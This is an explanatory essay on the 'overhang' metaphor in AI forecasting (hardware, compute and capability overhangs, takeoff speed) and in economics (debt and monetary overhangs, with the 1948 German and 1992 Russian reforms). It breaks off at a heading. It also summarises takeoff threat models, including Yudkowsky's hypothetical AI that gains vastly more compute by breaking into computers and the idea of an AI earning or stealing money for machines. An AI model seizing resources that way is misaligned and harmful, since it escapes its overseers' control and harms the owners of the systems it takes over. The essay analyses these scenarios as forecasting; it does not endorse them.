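# The capability overhang metaphor in AI and in other fields

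## What "overhang" means and the ideas needed to follow the debate

An overhang is a stock of unused capacity that could come into use quickly once an obstacle is removed. In artificial intelligence (AI), the word first described computers that were more powerful than existing software could exploit. It now also covers training runs that developers could suddenly enlarge, abilities that nobody has yet found in existing AI models, and abilities that people know about but don't use. Economists use the word too, and similar patterns appear in the history of invention and in biology. Forecasters argue about overhangs because an overhang, if one exists, could compress years of expected progress into months.

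A school can have an overhang. Suppose it buys 300 laptops in April, but the supplier ships them without power adapters, so they sit unused until October. When the adapters arrive, 300 pupils are online by lunchtime. The wireless network, which the school's technician had planned to expand over the coming year, fails that afternoon. The laptops have not improved since April, but none of them could be used until the adapters came.

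Four questions define an overhang, in a school or anywhere else:

1. What has accumulated? (Here, 300 laptops.)
2. What holds it back? (The lack of adapters.)
3. What would release it? (A delivery.)
4. How fast would the release be, compared with people's ability to respond? (One morning, against a technician's year.)

The adapters are the binding constraint, meaning the one missing or restricted input that keeps the rest of the stock from being used. If the pupils had also lacked login accounts, the van would have changed nothing, and anyone who had counted only laptops and adapters would have wrongly forecast a surge. What holds the stock back is a separate question from what would release it, because people often do not control the missing input. The school can phone its supplier, but a company waiting for a scientific discovery cannot order one. If a law holds a company back, a repeal,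 a court ruling or a move abroad might free it.

The school's case is troublesome because the laptops reached pupils so quickly. If the adapters had arrived ten a week, the pupils would have received the same laptops over thirty weeks, and the technician would probably have kept up.

### Four meanings in AI

Hardware overhang is the oldest of the AI meanings. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, was using the term by 2008. *Hardware overhang* (2018), by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, defines it as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software. A training-compute overhang is how much developers could quickly enlarge their biggest training run if they wanted to and were free to. In *Taboo "compute overhang"*, Stein-Perlman (2023) thought this was the best candidate for a standard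 meaning, but he preferred that people drop the term or define it each time.

A hidden capability is something a trained model can do that nobody has yet found or drawn out. An unused capability is something people know a model can do but mostly do not use it for. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) uses "capability overhang" in roughly this second sense. *Takeoff*, a chapter of an online textbook on AI safety, adds a data overhang, which is like a hardware overhang but with data in place of chips. Plenty of training data exists, but no algorithm can yet make full use of it.

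All four main meanings can hold at once, and any of them can fail alone. Imagine a developer, Larkfield, whose one model does bookkeeping.

- Firms and universities around the world own enough chips to run ten million copies of an AI that could manage a whole business, but nobody has written that AI. This is a hardware overhang.
- Larkfield used 10,000 chips for its largest training run and has 100,000 standing ready, so it could start a run ten times as large next month. This is a training-compute overhang.
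- Its model can detect a certain kind of invoice fraud if a user pastes in two years of records in the right order, and nobody has tried. This is a hidden capability.
- Every accountant knows that the model can reconcile accounts, and one firm in twenty lets it. This is an unused capability.

These overhangs can disappear separately. If the business-managing AI needed so much computation that all the world's chips could run only fifty copies, there would be no hardware overhang. AI Impacts describes this opposite case, in which the first such AI is expensive and rare. Larkfield's spare chips, its model's fraud trick and its slow customers would not change. If Larkfield had already put all 100,000 chips into its last run, only the training-compute overhang would disappear. Larkfield would then have to wait for a new data centre, and *Trends in AI*, a set of running estimates from the research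 group Epoch AI, puts the building time for the very largest at about two years. If every firm started reconciling its accounts with the model, the unused capability would disappear, but the fraud trick would stay hidden. If a tester found the fraud trick by chance and published it, it would become an unused capability until customers adopted it.

So "there is a large overhang" is too vague to be a forecast until the speaker specifies whether to check it by counting the world's chips or one company's, testing a model, or surveying its customers.

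Elicitation is the work of drawing an ability out of a trained model. It can involve better prompts, tools, extra computation or a little further training. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* gives two forecasts for each of its tests of AI agents, a cautious one for untuned agents and a higher one for agents with better prompts, tools and scaffolds. A scaffold, or harness, is the software around a model that lets it take actions and work in steps. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, says that Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 was compelling in late 2025 less because of the model itself than because a change to its harness suddenly made it far more useful.

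### Compute, algorithms and orders of magnitude

People in the field use "compute" as a noun for computation, or for the machines that supply it. Training compute is what a developer spends to create a model. Inference compute is what somebody spends each time the model runs. Say that training a model takes 1,000,000 units of computation and producing one answer takes 1 unit. A data centre that performs 10,000 units a day finishes the training in 100 days, and from then on it can produce 10,000 answers every day. Whoever can afford to create a model can usually afford to run it a great deal, and much of the argument about hardware starts from that imbalance. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* puts a third and still larger use ahead of both, the computation that researchers spend searching for a design that works. (AGI, artificial general intelligence,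 means AI that can do roughly whatever a human mind can.)

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so going from 10 to 10,000 is three orders of magnitude. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, though the rate could be anywhere from fourfold to sixfold. Fivefold growth is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months. So if Larkfield can start a run ten times as large next month, its training-compute overhang equals about 17 months of ordinary growth.

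Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that achieves the same performance with less computation. If a task took 100 units last year and takes 50 this year, the same chips now do twice the work. The effect can be large. *Computing Overhang*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, cites an example from outside AI that appeared in a 2010 report by the US president's science advisers. A benchmark problem in production planning became about 43 million times faster to solve between 1988 and 2003, with hardware contributing a factor of roughly 1,000 and algorithms a factor of 43,000. Over fifteen years, that averages about 1.6-fold a year from hardware and twofold from algorithms. This is only one benchmark, and progress on other problems may have been quite different.

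### Takeoff and discontinuity

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. *Takeoff* describes a slow one as lasting months or years and a fast one as lasting perhaps days or hours. Some writers count from an earlier point, before AI reaches human level, so two people who both expect a "slow takeoff" may mean different periods.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) contains a small model of how a takeoff could speed up. It places capability F on a scale from 0, an AI that has automated coding, to 1, an AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. Progress then follows a short formula:

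pace of progress = θ · e^(ρF) · x^ε

x is the compute that goes into research, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent ε is one half, so quadrupling the compute only doubles the pace. The middle term represents AI helping with the research, and ρ is set so that, for the same compute, research runs ten times as fast at the top of the scale as at the bottom. With total compute doubling every six months, the first half of the scale takes about 15 months and the second half about 3. If research keeps a constant share of the compute, progress is about 7.5 times as fast at the halfway mark as at the start, and about 28 times as fast by the end.

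That is quick, but no month in the model contains a jump. Progress can be fast and still be continuous. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expects merely very powerful AI to come before incredibly powerful AI, probably by some years. His picture would still count as continuous even if the gap were short.

A discontinuity is a jump in some measure of progress to well above the level that people would have expected from its earlier trend. These two invented series start and finish at the same values:

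| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady doubling | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
| Jump above trend | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 320 |

The doubling series gains 160 in its last year, more than in all the earlier years together. It still contains no discontinuity, because anyone who had noticed the doubling would have predicted 320 exactly. The other series had gained 10 a year and then gained 270 in a single year. At the earlier rate that gain would have taken 27 years, so it came 26 years early.

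AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a long study of past technologies, measures each jump in progress by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it came. It calls a jump of ten to a hundred years moderate and a bigger one large. By this measure, nuclear weapons came about 7,000 years early in energy released per weight of explosive, while the rating of the best chess program never got ten years ahead of its trend between 1984 and 2018. The researchers examined 38 trends that they had picked because they looked likely to contain jumps, and found ten events that clearly put some measure a century or more ahead.

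How early a technology arrived depends a good deal on which curve the researcher draws through the earlier points. The *Great Eastern*, a giant nineteenth-century steamship, was about 400 years early if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years early if their growth rate had been rising.

Real data can also combine a jump with a change of slope. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability. On three of them, two separate lines fit best, one for older models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The reasoning models started higher, and their line was two to three times as steep. The fourth measure, on which models get only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

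Over time, a faster rate of progress matters more than a one-off jump. Epoch AI's capabilities index rises 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 points a year for other models. A one-off jump of 12 points would equal two years of progress at the slower rate. The faster rate adds 8 extra points a year, so its total gain would match that jump after eighteen months and exceed it from then on.

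Counting in decades also has a drawback. It suits ships and cathedrals but can miss a change that matters a lot to people planning around AI. In the autumn of 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined internal data at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR found the company had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before. METR cautioned that the speed-up might apply only to well-specified tasks. Two years' progress in one year puts a company one year ahead of its old trend, while AI Impacts requires ten years for a moderate discontinuity.

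### Why the timing matters

The two invented series each gain 310 units of ability over five years, so safety testers who can examine 62 new units a year would finish exactly on time if the gains came evenly. With steady doubling, they fall behind near the end and finish with 116 units unexamined, nearly two years of work. With the jump, they are mostly idle for four years and end up 208 units behind, more than three years of work. Smooth growth can also overwhelm the testers if it is fast enough, so the absence of a jump is only partly reassuring.

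Testing is one of the quicker responses. When people find a prompt that makes today's models ignore their safety rules, developers can fix the fault in the next version, but *Takeoff* points out that this works only if the next version is not too powerful to fix. Laws take longer. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, estimates in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to act and that a new drug usually takes seven to eight years to get through American or European regulators. He has an interest in how governments regulate AI, but neither figure is outlandish. Both are much longer than the 18 months that *Agreements Have a Clock* allows for its whole scale.

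The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may lock in measures that do not work, while those who wait for better evidence may leave the public exposed. An overhang makes waiting worse, because much of the evidence about what the stock can do appears only when it is released.

How much worse it is depends on whether anyone can see the stock beforehand. The school's technician saw the 300 boxes every morning and had all summer to order a bigger router. Similarly, analysts can count chips and survey users, and a government can plan around the totals, but they have no comparable way to count abilities that nobody has found.

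## The word in economics: debt, money and unsold stock

Economists were arguing about how to measure overhangs by 1990, well before the word's earliest known uses in AI. For most of its history, though, the word referred to a physical projection, such as part of a ship or a roof. Merriam-Webster's *Overhang* dates the noun to 1853, when it meant the projecting part of a ship's bow or stern. Webster's Revised Unabridged Dictionary's *Overhang* (1913) lists projecting eaves, bows and machine parts, and gives "to impend" as a rare meaning of the verb. More recently, Dictionary.com's *overhang* adds "an excess or surplus", as in an overhang of office space, and "a threat or menace", two senses that writers on AI often combine.

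Nobody seems to have recorded where those writers got the word. They may have borrowed it from finance or from talk about upgrading computers, or they may have pictured something heavy jutting out overhead. The dates are consistent with a borrowing from economics but don't prove it. Merriam-Webster's synonym page for *overhang* quotes a 2026 sentence from *Fortune* about the "capability overhang" but gives no origin for the AI sense.

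Of the economists' overhangs, surplus money looks most like a stock of idle chips. Debt overhang works almost the other way round.

### Debt that blocks new investment

Suppose a firm owes its creditors 100, due next year, and its assets are worth 80. Its managers find a project that would cost the owners 10 and add 15 to the firm's value. If the owners refuse to fund it, the creditors take the 80 and the owners get nothing. If they pay, the creditors take the full 95 and the owners lose their 10. So the owners refuse, even though the project is worth 5 more than it costs.

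The finance scholar Stewart Myers worked out when owners will behave like this. Myers (1976), in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing*, the working-paper version of an article from the following year, starts with a firm that has no assets yet. Its owners invest only if the project's value exceeds its cost plus the payment they have promised to creditors. If the firm already has some assets, but not enough to cover the debt, the condition becomes:

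value added > cost + (debt − existing assets)

Here the right-hand side is 10 + 20 = 30, so the owners would turn down a project that cost 10 and added 29. This happens only if the debt falls due after the chance to invest has passed. If it fell due earlier, the creditors would take over the firm and carry out the project themselves.

The creditors could cut their claim to 83. The owners would then put in 10 and get 12 back, and the creditors would collect 83 instead of 80. Any claim between 80 and 85 leaves both sides better off. Myers thought such deals possible but costly, partly because managers acting for the owners have a reason to make the project look poor, so the creditors cannot rely on their account of it. A contract that obliged the firm to accept every good project would have the same problem, since a court would have to rely on the managers' estimate. Firms do accept some restrictions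 when they borrow, for example on paying dividends, and Myers compares them to Odysseus, whose crew tied him to the mast before he could hear the Sirens.

Myers made this argument in terms of "risky debt". By the 1980s economists were calling the problem a debt overhang and applying the term to whole countries. Krugman (1988), in *Financing vs. Forgiving a Debt Overhang*, defines a debt overhang as an inherited debt so large that creditors do not confidently expect full repayment.

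Suppose a country owes 100 now but can pay only 20. Next year it will be able to pay either 110 or 30, with even odds. Ignoring the time value of money, creditors can expect 20 now and 70 next year, or 90 in all. No outsider will lend the missing 80, because the most that anyone can expect back is 70. The existing creditors might still lend it, because if they refuse, the country defaults in disorder and they collect perhaps 40. Lending loses them 10 on average on the new loan but raises the total they can expect to 90. Each creditor would prefer the others to do the lending.

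The creditors can expect the full 90 only if they take all 110 in the good case. The country then gains nothing by doing well, so its government has little reason to invest or fix its budget. Krugman concludes that creditors may collect more if they forgive some of the debt. But if the country then strikes oil, they will have given up money they could have collected. He suggests tying repayment to things the country cannot influence, such as world oil prices, which would reduce the trade-off but not remove it.

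A debt overhang therefore fits badly with AI writers' definition. In the school, the stock was the laptops, which sat unused because adapters were missing. In the indebted firm, the stock is the debt, which itself holds the firm back and which nobody hopes to put to use. Any unused capacity lies in the projects that the owners refused, and those need not accumulate. Myers assumes that an investment opportunity loses some or all of its value if the firm lets it pass. Cancelling the debt after five years would let the firm pursue the projects available then, but many of the earlier ones would be gone.

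### Money with nothing to buy

Suppose a family earns 100 a week in a country where the law fixes prices, and the shops have only 70 worth of goods for it to buy. The family puts the other 30 in a drawer each week, and after a year the drawer holds 1,560. It would spend this money if the shops had more to sell. Economists call cash that people hold for this reason a monetary overhang.

Dornbusch and Wolf (1990), in *Monetary Overhang and Reforms in the 1940s*, a paper that the journal Análise Econômica (1991) later published, describe one way to measure it. They start from velocity, which is a country's yearly income divided by its stock of money. If V₀ is velocity in some earlier, normal year and V is velocity now, then:

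overhang = V₀ / V − 1

In Germany, velocity was 3.73 in 1937 and 0.18 just before the 1948 reform. By that measure, Germans held almost 21 times as much money as their official income required. Dornbusch and Wolf warn that such figures can be misleading, because they leave out black-market trade and because output may rise once controls are lifted. Cottarelli and Blejer (1992), in *Forced Saving and Repressed Inflation in the Soviet Union, 1986-90*, point out that Soviet citizens kept most of their wealth as money, so part of the growing stock was voluntary saving. Economists could count the roubles fairly well, but they had to estimate how much of the money people would rush to spend.

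**West Germany, June 1948.** The Nazi government paid for much of its rearmament and war by creating money. It froze prices in 1936 and wages in 1938. By the end of 1944 Germany had nearly 14 times as much money as in 1933, while official prices had risen by 20%. Three years after the war, an average hour's work earned 0.95 Reichsmarks, and one cigarette cost 7 Reichsmarks on the black market.

On 20 June 1948 the western Allies replaced the Reichsmark with the Deutsche Mark, and most price controls ended at the same time. Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, writes in *The economic and currency reform of 1948* that each person received 40 new marks at first and another 20 soon afterwards, and that wages were converted one for one. For every 100 Reichsmarks in the bank, he says, savers got only 5 new marks to use and 5 in a blocked account. The authorities later cancelled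 3.50 of the blocked money, released 1 and set aside 0.50 for investment. That left 6.50, which matches the 93.5% cut in the money supply that Hansson (1991) reports in *The Importance of Being Earnest*.

Goods filled the shops overnight. The black-market price of butter fell from 195 times the official price on 19 June to about four times that price by the end of the month. Absence from work, which had averaged 14.7% over the previous six months, fell to 6.3% in July. The index of industrial production (1936 = 100) rose from 51 in June to 79 at the end of the year.

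The reformers destroyed most of the monetary overhang rather than releasing it. The goods that reached the shops came from a second stock, which firms had been hoarding because they did not want Reichsmarks. The reformers also kept firms short of cash at the start to make them sell their inventories. The hoarded goods could be sold only once, and the growth of the following years depended on other things, including tax cuts, heavy investment, American aid and more than 10 million refugees looking for work.

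Historians also dispute how much of the jump in output was real. Ritschl (1985) describes earlier estimates by Manz and Abelshauser, who put true production before the reform 6 to 13% above the official figures, depending on the zone. They concluded that the reform had not really sped up growth, because firms were now reporting output they had previously hidden. That correction seems too small to explain the whole jump. Even if June's figure was really 58 rather than 51, output still rose by more than a third in six months, to 79. But firms may have hidden far more than usual in the last weeks before the reform.

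The recovery was also rougher than its reputation suggests. There was still too much money after the cut, and Hansson finds that prices rose at an annual rate of 30% in the second half of 1948. The central bank then tightened credit and prices fell, but unemployment rose from 5.3% in December 1948 to 12.2% in March 1950.

**Russia, January 1992.** In early 1991 the Soviet government attempted a partial confiscation by exchanging the 50 and 100 rouble notes, but this brought only brief relief. Zhukov's *Monetary Aspects of Russian Transition* reports that cash in circulation across the Soviet Union almost doubled during 1991, from 136 billion roubles to 264 billion. On 2 January 1992 Russia's new government lifted price controls on about 90% of final goods without withdrawing the excess cash.

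Prices rose by 245% that month, according to TASS's *Key facts about the '90s price liberalization in Russia* (2016). Zhukov gives the same figure, from the state statistics committee, but also cites a government estimate of 205% and an independent one of 460%, so the exact number is unreliable. If prices rose by 245%, 1,000 roubles of savings bought in late January what 290 roubles had bought in December.

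The shortages did end, as TASS reports, but because people were buying far less, not because more was being produced. Estimates of the fall in real consumer spending between December and April range from 40 to 63%. The IMF's *After the Fall* puts Russian output per head at its lowest in 1998, 39% below its 1991 level, though with large measurement errors. Freeing prices was only one of many shocks, since trade among the former Soviet republics and their allies was also collapsing. Still, Russia had no surge in output comparable to West Germany's. The family's 1,560 was a claim on goods that nobody had made, and letting prices rise reduced the value of that claim.

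Spare cash on its own should cause one burst of inflation, which ends once prices are high enough to absorb it. In Russia, prices rose more than sevenfold again between the end of January and the end of the year, so the old overhang cannot explain most of that year's inflation. New money was still arriving. The IMF account mentions an estimate that Russia's transfers of roubles to other former Soviet states approached 10% of Russian national income. Zhukov puts more weight on monopoly. In a survey of 5,885 machinery products from the late 1980s, 87% had a single producer, and a monopolist freed from price controls can charge more and produce less.

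By December 1992, Russian prices were about 26 times as high as a year earlier. Anyone who kept cash through the year lost about 96% of its value, slightly more than German savers had lost by decree.

### Stock that everyone expects to see sold

In financial markets, an overhang is a block of shares or goods so large that the prospect of its sale lowers the price. Journalists also use the word loosely for almost any worry that keeps a price down. Merriam-Webster's examples include a CNBC sentence that describes "market sentiment" itself as an overhang.

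Suppose a company's founder owns 30 million of its 100 million shares, and a contract bars her from selling before June. The shares would trade at 10 if she kept hers and at 8 if she sold. If everyone is sure in March that she will sell, nobody will pay 10 for a share that will be worth 8 in three months, so the price drops to about 8 in March and barely moves on the day of the sale. If investors think the odds are even, the price stays near 9 and moves by about 1 when she announces her decision. She owns the same number of shares in both cases, but the price change in June depends on how surprised investors are. A large, empty office tower can have the same effect on nearby buildings, because tenants who expect cheap space next year will bargain for lower rents now.

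Inflation in Russia also rose before the government freed prices in January 1992. The monthly rate was between 2 and 4% from May to September 1991. It reached 12.8% in October, when rumours spread that prices would be freed, and 32.4% in December. The rumours were probably only part of the cause, since the authorities were also creating money quickly.

Germans had even more warning. More than 100 plans for a currency reform appeared between 1945 and 1948, and in the last week before the actual reform the black-market price of a cigarette rose from 5 Reichsmarks to 50. When investors foresee the founder's share sale, most of the price change happens before June. But German firms that foresaw a better currency held their goods back until they could sell for it, and some probably stockpiled unreported production, which made the release on 21 June larger.

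## Hardware waiting for software

People first talked of an overhang in AI because of computers that had been bought for office work, websites and games. They worried that somebody would eventually work out how to make such machines think, and that a great many of them would already be in use.

Writers had long expected growing computer power to produce AI. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) cites versions of this idea by Ray Solomonoff in 1985, Vernor Vinge in 1993 and Hans Moravec in 1999. These three writers forecast when human-level AI would come. By 2008 Yudkowsky was asking what would happen in the hours and weeks afterwards. His use of "overhang" for AI is the earliest well-known one, though the word may have circulated in conversation before that.

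### Several overhangs, 2008 to 2014

Yudkowsky imagined an AI that rewrites its own program, running on a thousand processors and improving so slowly that its next set of changes would take fifty years. It then gets 10,000 times as much computing power by breaking into badly defended computers or by earning money and renting more machines. Yudkowsky conceded that this might make the AI only ten times as fast, but the fifty years of work would then take five, and every later improvement would also run on all the extra machines. He compared the AI to a pile of uranium, in which adding more uranium can be enough to start a chain reaction.

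Yudkowsky saw a subtler overhang in the speed of the chips. A processor of the time went through about two billion cycles a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times, a ratio of 20 million. He suspected that the brain uses so many neurons at once mainly because each is so slow, and that a well-designed program on a mid-sized cluster could think much faster than a person. The comparison overstates the chip's advantage, since one cycle does very little and billions of neurons can work together. AI has also developed differently since then, and today's models depend on chips that do huge numbers of calculations in parallel. Yudkowsky's list ended with experimental data that people had gathered but not used efficiently.

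In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon described a "computing overhang", in which copies of a newly written AI could soon outnumber people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom then gave the idea a place in a general theory of takeoff in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 6*, the notes and discussion of an online reading group, sets out his basic equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

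Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If effort doubles while recalcitrance halves, progress is four times as fast. An overhang is one reason why recalcitrance might be low just when an AI reaches human level. Besides the hardware overhang, Bostrom suggested there could be a content overhang, because a machine that had learned to read could quickly absorb the internet. There could also be an algorithm overhang, a stock of improvements people had already designed, though he thought this less likely.

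Bostrom argued that once copies of an AI can earn money, investors will bid for machines to run them on, and the cost of running one more copy should rise until it roughly equals what the copy earns. He also thought that a great deal depended on how much hardware the first system needed. A million dollars would pay for thousands more copies of a system that ran on a personal computer, but copying one that needed a supercomputer would be much more expensive.

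### Why a late arrival would be a sudden one

How much hardware the first system needs, compared with how much is available, was the subject of a talk that Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg gave in October 2010. Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, summarised it the next day. A singularity here means a runaway rise in machine intelligence, and the talk began from a common argument for expecting one:

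1. A computer as powerful as a human brain will be cheap by about 2040.
2. Within 30 years of that, somebody will write the software for human-level AI.
3. Human-level AI will start an intelligence explosion, in which AIs design better AIs, which design better ones still.
4. So an intelligence explosion will happen by 2070.

Critics usually dispute the claim that software will follow hardware within 30 years, and Shulman and Sandberg found some evidence for the critics' view. Hardware had improved about a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown about twentyfold, but AI had not improved nearly as much. Better hardware had helped with chess, computer vision and text processing, though better software had often helped more. Perhaps progress in AI depended on a few rare insights, each of which required the results of earlier experiments, in which case extra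 money would not speed it up much. Sandberg guessed that 10,000 researchers working for one year could not match 1,000 working for ten.

How much hardware will be available when the software works? Suppose one human-level AI needs a fixed amount of computation to run, the biggest project can first afford that amount in 2040, and the amount it can afford doubles every two years.

| Software ready in | Copies on the first day | Copies two years later |
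|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 1 | 2 |
| 2050 | 32 | 64 |
| 2060 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| 2070 | 32,768 | 65,536 |

If the software is ready in 2040, people have twenty years to get used to AI before there are a thousand copies, but if it is ready in 2060, there are a thousand copies on the first day. The project could instead use the hardware to run fewer copies faster, or a bigger version, if the software allowed it.

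So someone optimistic about software should expect AI to come early and at first grow only as fast as hardware does, while a pessimist should expect it to come late and very sharply. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for a singularity that was both late and smooth.

The late case worried him more. After decades of disappointing progress, few governments or companies would still be paying for precautions when the breakthrough came, and whoever made it would have strong reasons to move first and cut corners on safety. He suggested building institutions that could last through the wait, or deliberately slowing the improvement of hardware, though he asked who would want to do that. Researchers could also try to remove the software bottleneck early, or pursue brain emulation (scanning a brain and simulating it), where hardware might be the main limit. But if neuroscience were the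 main limit instead, unused hardware would accumulate in the same way.

The arithmetic is sound, but the argument relies on some strong assumptions. If hardware stopped improving in 2046, it could run only 8 copies of software that arrived in 2060, not 1,024. The argument also assumes that the software arrives all at once and that people could have discovered it without the later hardware. Old computer programs provide some evidence on both points.

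### New software on old machines

Chess is a convenient example because people and programs share one rating scale, called Elo. A player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score about 64% of the points in their games. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, was rated about 2850 when he lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997. Deep Blue was a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips, and its program was simple by later standards.

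*Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), by the LessWrong contributor hippke, estimated how small a computer could have played chess at Kasparov's level with a better program. Hippke ran about 10,000 games between copies of Stockfish 8, a strong modern program, and let some copies search fewer positions than others. In this simulation, Stockfish 8 played at Kasparov's level with about as much computing power as a 486 desktop PC from 1994, although it was allowed more memory than a PC of that age might have had.

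The first test matched old computers to the simulation by their general speed ratings. hippke's *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) used recorded speeds of Stockfish itself on old PCs, which moved the match to a PC from about 1997. Speeds for machines that old could still be wrong by a factor of a few. Ordinary PCs running the programs of their own day reached Kasparov's level in about 2006, so better software could have saved about nine years. For chess, hippke puts the hardware overhang at ten years at most.

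Extra hardware also mattered less as the program got stronger. When Stockfish went from examining 17,000 positions per move to 1.1 million, a 64-fold increase, it gained 766 points. A further 16-fold increase added only 97. In a field like that, someone who suddenly acquired a thousand times as much hardware might be able to run many more good players without getting a much better one.

Some software progress does not mean that older computers were underused. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, distinguished programs that are better on any machine from programs that are better suited to big machines. Only the first kind could have helped somebody with a PC in 1995. He offered up to $10,000 for a test in both directions. The tester would cut the new program's computing power until it could only just beat the old program on old hardware,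 then give the old program increasing amounts of modern hardware until it caught up with the new one. In his made-up example, the new program needs only a hundredth of the old hardware to beat the old program, but the old program needs 10,000 times the new hardware to catch up.

hippke had already done much of the test on old hardware, and tried the other half in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, lost all 1,000 of its games against a recent Stockfish, which made it impossible to say how far behind it was. A closer match worked better. The 2013 version of Stockfish needed about 32 times as much computation to draw level with the 2021 version. Over the same eight years, a good desktop processor had become about 8 times as fast at running the program. hippke credits software with 50 to 70% of the gain in playing strength, though all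 the games were very short. The factor of 32 probably overstates what chess players were missing in 2013, because some of it comes from adaptation to faster machines.

The production-planning benchmark that became 43 million times faster has a clearer history. *Designing a Digital Future*, the 2010 report behind that figure, puts the solution time at 82 years with the computers and methods of 1988, and at about one minute in 2003. *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2017) describes what appears to be the same problem, with about 400,000 constraints and 1.6 million variables. On a computer in 2002, the 1988 software took 29.8 days to solve it. On the same type of machine, the 1997 software took an hour and a half and the 2003 software took 59.1 seconds.

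That is a speed-up of about 43,500 with no change in hardware. The two accounts are consistent, since cutting 82 years to 29.8 days is a speed-up of about 1,000, which is the part due to hardware. A 1988 computer running the 2003 software would have needed about 17 hours instead of 82 years, though it might not have had enough memory. This benchmark is also famous partly because its numbers are so extreme.

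The effects are smaller but still large for other problems. Bixby's slides, presented for a company that sells such software, also cover planning problems in which some answers must be whole numbers, such as how many trucks to send. He estimates that 2017 software on a 1991 machine would beat 1991 software on a 2017 machine by a factor of about 300. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider made a similar swap in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, using programs that look for a way to make a long logical formula true. They ran 20-year-old programs on new computers and new programs on 20-year-old computers, and found that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

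There is little doubt that computers can go badly underused for years, but the improvements did not come all at once. Bixby's figures for the production plan show roughly a doubling every year, both before and after 1997, then little progress after 2004. The figures cover only three dates, so there could have been some jumps between them, but no single jump could explain all the improvement. Chess programs had perhaps ten years of surplus hardware and still improved steadily, as AI Impacts' work on discontinuities found. Programmers used up the surplus a little at a time. This is a counterexample to Sandberg's doubt about "late but smooth" progress, at least for narrow tasks.

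Bixby describes something close to Bostrom's algorithm overhang. Mathematicians had been publishing methods for whole-number problems since the 1950s, but commercial programs mostly kept using an approach from the 1960s. On his chart of software releases, Bixby marks 1998 as the year when developers "mined" this "theoretical backlog".

Chess also gives reason to doubt that people could have written the software earlier. hippke notes that Stockfish's developers test each change by having the program play thousands of quick games. Programmers in 1997 could have run the finished program on their PCs, but developing it on those PCs might have taken a very long time. The problem is worse for neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following rules that somebody wrote. In the discussion of Christiano's proposal, one reader mentioned KataGo, a neural network that plays the board game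 Go. Even on a single processor core, with almost no searching ahead, it beats older programs running on large clusters. But the reader thought nobody could plausibly have trained such a network on hardware from twenty years earlier.

### Would anyone leave the hardware idle?

If hardware is cheap and useful, developers should start using it long before their AI reaches human level. *Superintelligence 6* made this objection in 2014 and applied it to content as well, asking why an AI that could read very fast would reach human level without having already read most of the internet.

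The objection has turned out to be right about content. Developers train language models on text from the web, and early models had already processed a great deal of it when they could still barely hold a conversation. Models may learn more from the same text with better methods, but the web is no longer an untapped source of knowledge for a future, more capable system.

It has held up fairly well for hardware too. Training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, much faster than chips have improved, which means developers have been buying, renting and building as much hardware as they could. An AI trained on some of the world's largest clusters cannot suddenly gain 10,000 times as much hardware. Yudkowsky's slow AI on a thousand processors would be a small project today.

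One reply in the reading group was that the ability to use hardware might itself jump. Perhaps the right algorithm is so unlike the alternatives that it does nothing useful until the last piece is in place. Developers would then have had no reason to buy hardware for it, and all the hardware people owned for other purposes would suddenly become more valuable. The person who made this reply acknowledged that it moves the problem elsewhere. A forecaster would now have to explain why the algorithm would improve so suddenly, and the existing hardware does not explain that, although it would make the jump bigger if it happened.

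Another possibility was that a human-level AI could earn or steal the money for more machines. The same participant thought this might matter for a few people in a basement, but hardly for a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which would already have the machines.

But hardware can be part of an overhang even when it is busy. The 1988 computer in the planning example would have been busy for all 82 years. *Computing Overhang* makes a similar point about large AI projects, which can fill almost any computer by searching more possibilities, even if that is a poor use of it. We can therefore infer from a full data centre that its owners have found something worth doing with it, but not how much more they could do with a better method. If someone found a way to run the same AI with a tenth of the computation, the same chips could run ten times as many copies as soon as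 the owners installed the new software.

How much of the world's hardware would count toward an overhang depends on the method the software uses. hippke points out that a program may need a particular kind of chip or a lot of memory, in which case older machines are useless to it, however many there are. Phones and office PCs have a lot of computing power in total, but most of them can't hold a large language model. The relevant hardware today is mostly in data centres, where somebody is already paying for it.

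### Room for half a million copies

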